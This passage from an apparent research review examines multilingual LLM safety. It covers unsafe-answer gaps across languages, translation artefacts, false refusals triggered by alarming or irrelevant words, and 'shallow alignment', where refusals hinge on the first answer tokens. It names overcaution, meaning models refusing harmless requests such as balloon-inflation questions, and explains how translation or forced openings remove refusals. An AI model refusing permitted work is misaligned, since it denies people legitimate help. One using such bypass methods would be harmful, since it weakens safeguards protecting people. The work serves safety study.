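Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of harmful requests, and again found 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53. They treat this as evidence that the reversal is not an artefact of one benchmark. But eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones. Some models clearly do worse in English on a given test, but which ones seems to depend partly on the requests.

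The researchers do not identify a mechanism, but suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. One possibility is that helpfulness training is as English-heavy as safety training, so a model with weak safety training might be most likely to comply in English. Another is that a model with little safety training in any language has little English-specific refusal behavior to lose when the language changes. Both ideas would fit the Grok results, but neither has much evidence yet. The reversal does show that moving away from English doesn't make every model less safe.

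### Mistranslation and incomprehension

Another possible explanation for the reversal is that models produced nothing harmful in the other languages because they failed to understand them. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, the only family where they saw signs of it. They had GPT-4.1-mini sort Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages into genuine responses and failures to understand. Failures made up 2.2% of answers overall and about 4% of those in Javanese. When the researchers excluded these failures and the few requests that the provider had blocked, the unsafe-answer rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali, so the order stayed the same. They also read 300 pairs of answers from reversed configurations and found detailed compliance in English next to short refusals in the low-resource language.

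This excludes plainly confused replies, but it doesn't rule out partial understanding, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count every refusal as genuine. If Grok had recognized only two alarming words in a Javanese sentence and refused, its refusal would have counted as genuine.

Failure to understand the language matters more for weaker models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The open model Aya 101 looked much safer in Yoruba than in English, with a gap of −0.35 (negative values mean less vulnerable than in English). But it scored only 0.28 for Yoruba comprehension, and the paper attributes its apparent safety to that. The paper gives the same explanation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, which had smaller negative gaps in Yoruba.

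Bad translation could distort the results too. Zhang and colleagues measured translation quality with four automatic metrics and found a correlation of about −0.10 with $\tau$, the request-specific gap, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. The correlation was weaker on XSafety. Native speakers rated all the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with $\tau$ either.

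Still, some individual translations were bad enough to affect the results substantially. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, although the dataset's makers describe it as natively translated. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car, and GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the answers to it as unsafe. The mistranslation made models look less safe even though it had removed the harmful meaning. The hot-wiring request also accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps in the study, across seven languages, which probably helps explain why theft was the harm category with the largest gaps.

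The 1% figure also has a limited scope. The formula subtracts each language's general difficulty to get $\tau$, so if all the translations into a language were mediocre, the effect would mostly show up in $\gamma$ instead. And no native speaker rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, although these two languages had the highest share of requests that were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect (34% in Swahili and 44% in Javanese, against 17% to 27% elsewhere).

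Some gaps remained even where the translation was perfect. Native speakers looked at 30 such cases with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. For example, a request for somebody's US Social Security number was translated accurately into Bengali, but many countries have no equivalent. English-heavy safety data could cause failures like this, as could a model's limited knowledge of how Bengali speakers write about American paperwork.

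More requests also got mixed results in low-resource languages, with the same configuration refusing them on some attempts and answering them on others. A refusal rule that depends partly on English wording would cause this by leaving translated requests close to the boundary between refusing and answering. Poor understanding of the language would also produce mixed results.

### Seventy-nine languages

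Ten languages is a small sample, and most of the ten have plenty of text. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports a test of ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model handled safely in English, the mean rate of unsafe answers to the translated versions ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Counting only requests that a model answered safely in English keeps its English failures from being counted as failures of translation, but it also makes the measure one-sided. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and 12 in Bengali, and five of those 12 are requests that it handled safely in English. Its rate on this measure is 5 out of 80, or about 6%, even though it is safer in Bengali. A model that answered unsafely at random 10% of the time in every language would score 10%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain rates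 above 20% unless the models were also unsafe about that often in English. Still, the measure alone can't show whether a model is less safe overall outside English.

The unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models. This pattern could have a common cause in how developers train models, but Migone points out that it could also come from the translations. All ten models received the same ones, and machine translation into some languages produces poor or broken text. If the translations into one family were bad, every model would behave oddly there. The differences between models in the same languages are better evidence about training, because they were statistically significant, survived every control in the study, and can't easily be explained by a bad translation that all ten models share. However, the models may differ in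 how well they understand a language as well as in how well their safety training carries over to it.

The rankings of models were unstable. Nine of the ten models changed rank when the study calculated the same quantity from the same answers under three different conditioning schemes. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the result depends on how one decides that a request was "handled safely in English". A buyer who used this study to choose the model with the best multilingual safety could end up with a different model depending on the scheme.

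The research has a commercial connection. According to Welo Data (2026), a division of the translation company Welocalize, Migone was to present its 79-language study at the Web Summit in Qatar. A press release about an earlier version of the study (Welo Data, 2025) places the company in the AI training data industry, and a business that sells language data benefits from a finding that models need more of it. The release also made stronger claims than the 2026 paper, presenting the differences between language families as systematic, with the greatest increases in unsafe answers in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families. The paper's warnings about translation and rankings make the result less useful for selling data, which is some reason to trust the warnings.

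### Open models, with translated and localized requests

Open models are better suited to studying causes, because their developers sometimes publish the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues tested several with MSafeTemp, the dataset they built from English templates. One part starts from 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard English set, and covers 60 languages, while the other starts from 500 requests in WildGuardMix and covers 44. The models received the original English requests, translated versions with generic harmful details, and localized versions that replaced one of those details with a real group, institution or event from the local culture. Another model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the answers.

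The table gives the unsafe-answer rates in percent, with averages over languages for the translated and localized versions:

| Model | HarmBench: original English | Translated | Localized | WildGuardMix: original English | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
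| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Olmo looks like a clear case of overfitting to English. It gave no unsafe answers to the original HarmBench requests but gave them to 13.7% of the translated ones. Its rate rose in nearly every language on both parts of the test, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little text. Llama's rate fell from 13.0% on the original requests to 5.3% on the translated ones. This contrast roughly fits the overfitting account, since Olmo's documented safety sources appear to be almost entirely English, while Meta collected safety data in every language Llama supports. But Llama officially supports only eight languages, a small part of the 60 tested, and overfitting doesn't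 explain why Llama did worse in English than in other languages. The two models also differ in size, pretraining text and much else.

Olmo's perfect English score may be partly due to familiarity with the test requests. HarmBench has been public since 2024, and WildGuardMix is among the published training sources for a smaller Olmo 3 model. If the 32-billion-parameter version also trained on WildGuardMix, it may have already seen some of the English test requests with the correct refusals. That would be overfitting in the ordinary sense, and it would exaggerate the gap between languages.

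The English and translated requests also differ in more than language. The English column uses the original requests unchanged, while the translated versions have new harmful details and often new phrasing. On the WildGuardMix part, paraphrasing a template within a language raised unsafe-answer rates by up to 3.7 percentage points in all seven leading models that Neuwinger and colleagues compared. Paraphrasing did not have this effect on HarmBench, so Olmo's increase there is harder to attribute to rewording.

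Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% in all 60 languages, so a large gap between languages is not inevitable. GPT-OSS-20B did too, but it refused about a third or more of the harmless requests built from the same templates. These low rates could come from broad multilingual safety data or from English safety data that carries over well to other languages, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Unfamiliar local references lowered the unsafe-answer rate for most of the models, although one might expect them to raise it. Apertus-8B did worse on the HarmBench part. Naming a real group may make the harm easier to recognise than a generic description does, but the wording around the name may also differ in the localized versions.

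When Neuwinger and colleagues held the wording fixed and changed only the inserted detail, local and generic details led to unsafe answers about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that failed with either kind, only 40% to 45% failed with both. The researchers conclude that local details expose failures that translation misses. This is true, but generic details accounted for slightly more than half of the failures found with only one kind of detail. Results also depended on which generic detail was inserted, and testing only one per template would have missed about half of the templates that could fail. So some failures that seem to come from a model not understanding the local culture may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

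### From a gap to its cause

Smaller audits of Llama 3.1 8B show that results depend heavily on the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers to a total of 375 translated requests in five languages. In Yoruba, the model answered 6 of the 25 requests with added context unsafely. The African-language study, which used different requests, found the same model less vulnerable in Yoruba than in English. A small classifier labelled the six Yoruba answers unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker has checked those labels.

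*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. The brief, which covers tests for weapons and hacking risks, comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers. It gives no figures by company or language. It cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, but doesn't mention that English had the highest unsafe-answer rate in their pooled data.

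Tests of commercial products are also hard to interpret because many products combine a model with screening classifiers. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers or both. If an English-trained filter misses a request in Telugu, the product may give an unsafe answer that is little evidence of how the model itself learned to refuse. Automated grading can also be unreliable. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led joint tests by several governments, with more than 6,000 requests translated into ten languages. Automated grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

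Research on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes, suggests a broader cause than safety data. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages. They gave each model a statement with two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model assigned the higher probability per token. The models didn't have to write anything, so poor fluency could not garble their answers. All six favoured agreement more often in five languages nearly absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model.

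The gap was about the same on harmless and dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18 points on neutral subjects like entertainment and 20 on safety-critical ones like illegal activities. This suggests that a shortage of safety data in those languages is not the main cause, since the gap should then have been largest on dangerous topics, where safety training should have changed the models' English behaviour most. It suggests a more general cause, such as a poor grasp of the language or instruction training that is English-heavy as a whole. The result is only indirect evidence about refusals, because a model that prefers an agreeable reply won't necessarily give harmful help.

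These audits establish that many models, though far from all, are less safe in some other languages than in English. The audit scores alone don't show why Olmo rose from 0% to 13.7%. The cause could be English-heavy safety data, too little pretraining in other languages, or English test questions that the model had already seen. To attribute this gap to the safety data, researchers would need to vary that data and compare the resulting models. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested this more directly by training models on their multilingual data.

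## Experiments on the words that set off refusals

Translating a request changes its wording, its cultural setting and how well the model understands it at once. Three studies from 2026 avoided this problem by using only English and varying either the training answers or the request itself to find which parts of a request make a model refuse. Their results also imply that if English words cause some of a model's refusals, translation should remove mistaken refusals along with correct ones.

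### Stock refusals and alarming words

A typical refusal in a safety dataset combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with reasons for refusing. Kim and Kim tested whether the stock statement teaches a model to react to single words. They fine-tuned four base models with no earlier instruction training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the form of the refusals.

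The experiments measured false refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that Paul Röttger and co-authors wrote by hand to look alarming, and with a similar set called OKTest. Partial and overcautious answers counted as refusals. When asked a question in this style, how to blow up a balloon, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain after training on full refusals but gave cheerful instructions after training on the reasons alone.

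The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The last two columns come from two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
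| Reasons, then stock statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 different statements, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |

Dropping the stock statement raised the share of XSTest requests that the model answered from 39% to 71%. Safety fell only slightly. The model answered four more harmful requests in a hundred on MaliciousInstruct and no more on AdvBench, and it showed no consistent loss of safety on four harder sets of adversarial requests. For Mistral-7B, the share of XSTest requests answered rose from 49% to 75%.

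The phrase "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing, yet it caused almost as many false refusals as the apology did, so the false refusals seem to come largely from the fixed opening. A model that must begin every answer to a harmful request with the same few words can learn to produce them whenever a word like "bomb" appears. To explain why counterfeiting is illegal, it has to identify that the request is about counterfeiting. Reasons worked even better when they named the requested act, with 80% of XSTest requests answered, compared with 66% when they referred only to "such a request".

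Kim and Kim also measured how much removing a word changed the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. They inspected 79 XSTest requests by hand. After training on full refusals, the model was most sensitive to a risky word in 48 requests and to words that carried the request's meaning in 7. After training on reasons alone, it was most sensitive to words that carried the meaning in 78.

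The most direct test used five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Kim and Kim made five versions of the training data, each with the stock statement on only the 51 or so refusals whose request contained one chosen keyword. All the other refusals gave reasons only. They then tried 50 harmless requests per keyword on each resulting model. The table again gives the percentage answered:

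| Keyword in the harmless request | No stock statements in training | Stock statements on a different keyword | Stock statements on this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 80–86 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 80–86 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 64–70 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88–90 | 72 |

For every keyword, the model trained with the stock statement alongside that word answered least often. Some of the drops are tiny, since four percentage points is two requests out of 50. The "money" result is also less specific to its keyword, because answers to those requests fell from 60% to 42% whichever keyword had the stock statements. But if the choice of keyword made no difference, the matching model would answer least often on all five words only about once in 3,000 tries. About 50 examples were apparently enough to link a word to refusals.

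### The harmless parts of a harmful request

A model might associate harmless words with refusing, as well as alarming ones. Someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video also writes "Can you help me" and mentions making a video, and in training the refusal follows these harmless phrases along with the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. More broadly, a refusal trigger is any word or phrase that makes refusal more likely, whether or not the request is harmful.

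The researchers looked for these triggers by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. They then made three further versions, each less like the original. The last version of the filing-cabinet request is only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

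The main test used an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything to begin with. The table shows how often it refused these harmless requests, in percent:

| Harmless request | Before safety training | After training on refusals only | After training with ordinary examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Reworded, same details | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
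| Some details dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| General idea only | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model trained only on refusals refused nearly everything in this test, so its results are little help in identifying which cues mattered. When the training data also included ordinary examples, refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the requests became less similar to that data. Refusals fell similarly, from 67% to 32%, in Llama 2, which the researchers trained with a somewhat different method.

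Xue and colleagues take the fall in refusals as evidence that the model learned the triggers. That seems right, but the triggers may be details of the request rather than particular words. Refusals barely changed when the first rewording altered the phrasing but kept the details. They fell clearly only when details such as the filing cabinet were removed. A model that had learned to refuse requests about getting at documents in offices, however they were worded, would produce the same results. Translating the requests would distinguish these explanations, because it would keep every detail and change almost every word, but this experiment did not include a translation.

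In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal activity than requests that it answered. If a Swahili request produces similar activity, it might set off the same false refusal even if it shares no words with the training data.

The researchers then used the triggers to reduce refusals, adding 248 of these harmless requests to the training data with helpful answers. They compared this with adding about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With the Alpaca examples, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of arithmetic problems and nearly all of OR-Bench's difficult harmless requests, which look toxic but aren't. With the 248 matched examples, these rates fell to 1% and 59%. The model also became slightly less safe, failing to refuse 8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 1.4%. All these rates were measured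 by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

The Alpaca result is a poor baseline because a model that refuses arithmetic has learned something much cruder than a list of triggers. Still, the improvement fits the two-feature example. That example also predicts that such additions would improve refusals in Swahili, but this remains a guess because Xue and colleagues tested only in English.

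### One irrelevant word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, came closest to isolating the effect of a single word. They took a request, inserted one harm-related word that had no role in it, and counted refusals over ten answers with and without the word. They drew the words from a list of 99 and tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with up to 27 billion parameters.

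The main test used harmful requests that models often answered. On 321 of these, Qwen3.5-4B refused 39% of the time on average. Adding an irrelevant harm word raised its refusal rate by 31 percentage points at the start of the request, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. These figures cover only cases where the same model, in a separate chat, could pick out the word that did not belong. On 130 requests that all eight models had answered, such a word at the end raised every model's refusal rate by 10 to 49 points.

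The requests were harmful, so these extra refusals were correct, though for a poor reason. If the words in an English request help a model refuse correctly, it could fail to refuse some harmful requests once they are translated into a language where the equivalent words don't have that effect.

In one test of harmless requests, on Qwen3.5-4B alone, Zhang and colleagues used the ten words that most strongly shifted the model's internal state towards refusal. The words ranked highest on this measure were mostly sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. Adding one of the ten to 20 harmless requests, which the model otherwise almost never refused, raised the refusal rate by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. This makes the result less damning, because a request for a cake recipe that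 ends in a sexual term is strange, and a cautious reader might also wonder what the writer meant.

The models differed in which words they were sensitive to. The researchers ranked each model's vocabulary by how far a word pushed it towards refusal, and the correlations between these rankings ran from 0.29 to 0.81. Only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. If safety training on similar English data were the sole cause, one might expect closer agreement, but the models also differ in their pretraining, size and vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the training, and they note that their results do not show that safety training created the effect. The evidence for that comes from the other two studies, in which false refusals changed when the training data was changed, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

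### False refusals in other languages

If models rely on English words to decide when to refuse, both correct and false refusals should be rarer in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues published the figures needed to test this prediction. In MSafeTemp, they filled the same templates with harmful details and with harmless ones, such as a prop knife or a natural fertiliser. The harmless versions lack the most alarming words but keep the frame of a harmful request, so they resemble Xue's rewritten requests more than XSTest's prompts. Two other benchmarks, LinguaSafe and MORBench, also test for false refusals in several languages. But according to Neuwinger and colleagues, neither has harmful and harmless versions of the same template, and MORBench leaves out low-resource languages.

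The dataset also includes English requests made from the same templates. These are a fairer baseline than the unmodified HarmBench requests. Olmo-3.1-32B answered 0.2% of them unsafely, compared with 13.7% of the translations, so the templates don't explain Olmo's gap between languages.

The table gives both rates for three models on the HarmBench part, in percent. The English row uses the template versions.

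| Language | Olmo-3.1-32B: unsafe | False refusal | Apertus-70B: unsafe | False refusal | Llama-3.3-70B: unsafe | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| German | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| French | 2.4 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| Dutch | 6.6 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| Greek | 24.4 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 2.9 |
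| Hungarian | 21.9 | 0.5 | 24.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Yoruba | 16.8 | 1.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Average over languages | 13.7 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo and Apertus behaved as predicted. Both refused more harmless requests in English than in most other languages, and both gave fewer unsafe answers in English than they did on average in other languages. In every language where Olmo answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests unsafely, it refused about 5% or fewer of the harmless ones.

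Llama did the reverse, refusing almost no harmless requests in English but more than a quarter of those in Dutch, where it also gave hardly any unsafe answers. English words therefore can't be the main trigger for its refusals. Qwen3.5-27B fits neither pattern. It wrongly refused 4.3% of harmless requests in English and 3.5% on average, and gave almost no unsafe answers in any language. A rule based on meaning would produce these results, but a model that reacted to the same alarming concepts in every language could also have even rates.

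The second part of the dataset, from WildGuardMix, supports the prediction for Apertus but not clearly for Olmo. Apertus-70B refused 41.4% of the harmless English requests, compared with 7.5% on average. Olmo refused 7.5% in English and 6.1% on average, and it refused more in French (13.1%) and Italian (15.6%) than in English. Yet its unsafe-answer rate rose from 4.1% in English to 10.7% in translation. A rule tied to English wording doesn't explain well why Olmo lost correct refusals without losing many false ones.

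Labelling errors could also distort the comparison. The experts who checked a sample agreed with 79 of 80 labels in English and 79 of 80 in German, but with only 22 of 40 in Greek, and most of the disputes in the study concerned requests labelled harmless. Some "false" refusals in Greek may therefore be reasonable. If so, false refusals fall more for Olmo and Apertus than the table shows, and rise less for Llama. German is the safest comparison because the experts agreed with its labels as often as with the English ones, although only two people checked each language. All three models show the same pattern in German. Olmo and Apertus refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often than in English, and Llama refuses more.

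Even when a model refuses fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless look-alikes, reliance on English wording is only one possible reason. A model that reads Yoruba poorly would miss both the harmful meanings and the harmless look-alikes. The general preference for agreeable replies that Shah and co-authors found in low-resource languages would also lower both refusal rates. These explanations are more plausible for Yoruba than for German, which Olmo presumably reads well, but they can't be ruled out for Greek or Hungarian without measuring how well each model understands those languages.

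### Word lists, transliteration and mixed languages

A plain list of forbidden words shows what refusals would look like if they depended only on wording. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested such a list and four trained filters on hateful and harmless statements in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work at Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems of this kind. The filters flag text rather than answer it as chat models do, but the errors are comparable, since a filter can flag something harmless or miss something hateful.

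The list flagged 53% of the harmless English statements and missed 61% of the hateful English ones that contained no slurs or insults. In Arabic, where few of its entries matched, it flagged 4% of the harmless statements and missed all of the hateful ones. Across the eleven languages, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.91. The more of a language's words the list covered, the more harmless statements it flagged and the fewer hateful ones it missed.

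Olmo's results on the HarmBench part look similar, with many false refusals in some languages and many unsafe answers in others. But a negative correlation doesn't prove that a model is reacting to particular words. Sabadin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.73 for a trained toxicity classifier and traced it to calibration. The classifier gave typical harmless statements a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single cutoff of 0.5 was lenient in French and harsh in Portuguese. A chat model's overall readiness to refuse could likewise vary by language. This describes Llama quite well, since it is cautious in Dutch, lenient in Yoruba and Japanese, and closer to the lenient end in English.

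Writing Hindi in Latin letters also changes the surface of a request, because it keeps the words but not their usual spelling. On Hindi statements written this way, a small trained filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, missed 72% of the hate, against 15% in English, and flagged fewer harmless statements (23% against 41%). A rule tied to familiar wording would predict both differences. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 77% of the hate, so a larger model did not help. The test included no Hindi in its own script, so the cause could be the alphabet, the language or both. The larger filter also missed 63% of the hate in Arabic written in its ordinary script, while flagging slightly more harmless statements than in English. It was therefore much worse at telling hateful statements from harmless ones in Arabic, which a change in how readily it flags statements doesn't explain.

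There is less research on requests that mix languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yoo, Yang and Lee, who found that mixed-language requests drew unsafe answers more often than English ones. This could mean that refusals depend on English wording, or that the model processes mixed sentences poorly. Comparing mixed requests with fully translated ones would be more useful. If English words trigger refusals, a request that keeps "bomb" or "hack" in English should draw unsafe answers less often than one with every word translated.

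The insertion test would settle more, but no one seems to have published a version of it across languages. Zhang and colleagues used only English requests and words, leaving open whether a model's sensitivity to a word carries over to other languages. A simple experiment would add "kill" to one copy of a set of Swahili requests and the Swahili word for it to another, then compare the refusals. If only the English word increased refusals, the model would have tied refusal to English vocabulary. If both words increased refusals equally, the model would be reacting to the concept, and English wording could not explain why it refuses less in Swahili.

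## Refusals decided in the first words of the answer

An irrelevant harm word can push a model towards refusing before it has written anything, and Kim and Kim's experiments traced many false refusals to the stock opening that a model learns to produce. Both results fit the argument by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of the answer. They called this problem shallow alignment. If a model's refusals depend on a few English opening words, they might fail when the model would naturally begin its answer in Polish or Swahili.

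### Why changing a few tokens can be enough

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. SFT on a refusal raises this sum. DPO raises it for the refusal and lowers it for the harmful reply. Neither loss specifies which terms of the sum should change.

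A model can lower the DPO loss by changing only the probabilities of its first token. Suppose it initially opens with "Sure" 50% of the time and with "I", the start of the refusal, 5% of the time. If training swaps the two probabilities, the refusal becomes ten times as probable and the harmful reply a tenth as probable. The loss then falls to 0.49, as in the earlier DPO example, even though every later token keeps its old probability. If the trained model still opened with "Sure", it would continue just as it did before safety training.

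Ordinary training data does little to prevent this because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example answers don't write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. A model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises how it would continue from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the effect by the size of the training updates. In SFT, the update to a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once an answer begins "I cannot", the rest is fairly predictable, so the later tokens get smaller updates. They proved that if the base model is nearly certain of every token after some point, SFT or DPO by gradient descent leaves its predictions after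 that point almost unchanged.

Assuming that later tokens are nearly certain is a strong assumption. When Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama models on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to what they describe as around 0.5. At 0.5, a later token still gets half the maximum push, and a refusal has many more later tokens than early ones. The proof also limits how far training can move the weights in total. It therefore gives good reason to expect the largest changes at the start, but it doesn't show that later predictions must stay the same in practice. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains the dependence on token position differently, as a result of incomplete learning.

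### How much the opening matters

The safety-trained models that Qi and colleagues examined each began almost all of their answers to harmful requests with one or two stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 such requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and fixed the first words of each answer. The models wrote the rest themselves. The table gives their unsafe-answer rates in percent:

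| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest refusal opening, the base models were about as safe as finished chat models. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot help usually don't go on to help. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making these openings more likely.

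To check whether real safety training does this, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat models token by token. They paired the 330 requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and had both models predict each token of those answers. The measure of disagreement at position $k$ was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

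The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did. This makes models easier to misuse, because anything that changes how an answer begins can remove the refusal.

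The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because a chat model also differs from its base model in other ways. Some of the early divergence may come from learning to answer as an assistant.

Later evidence from other models also suggests that models decide early whether to refuse. In their experiments with irrelevant harm words, Zhang and colleagues examined the internal state of eight models at the last two positions before the answer. Adding a harm word shifted this state in a consistent direction. When the researchers pushed it the opposite way at those positions, they removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals the word had caused. Much of the decision was therefore in place before the answer began, although this test doesn't show how firmly the models would have kept to it later.

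### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the problem with training examples in which the answer starts with part of a harmful reply and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples made from 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came at the start of the answer, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also included ordinary requests with answers the model had given before this training.

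As intended, the model diverged more from the base model at later positions. Under three kinds of attack, unsafe-answer rates fell in every test, from 84.3% to 1.0% in the best case and from 36.5% to 18.4% in the worst. General quality barely changed, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But further training on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

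Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that the improvement did not come simply from extra safety training. They trained the same chat model on Qi's safety data in two ways. In one attack test, the model trained on plain refusals gave unsafe answers to 75% to 84% of requests, compared with 4% to 21% for the model trained on refusals that followed a harmful beginning. The second model still gave unsafe answers 18% to 34% of the time on a harder test that Lyu and colleagues created, and they argue that depth alone is an incomplete goal.

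A model can learn to keep refusing throughout an answer without getting better at telling which requests are harmful. In their study of refusal triggers, Xue and colleagues applied a version of this method to Llama 2, which raised its refusal rate on their rewritten, harmless requests from 22% to 67%.

Newer work suggests that how far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. In all three models tested, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 for staged training and 3.3 for standard DPO, so even standard DPO had some effect well past the opening.

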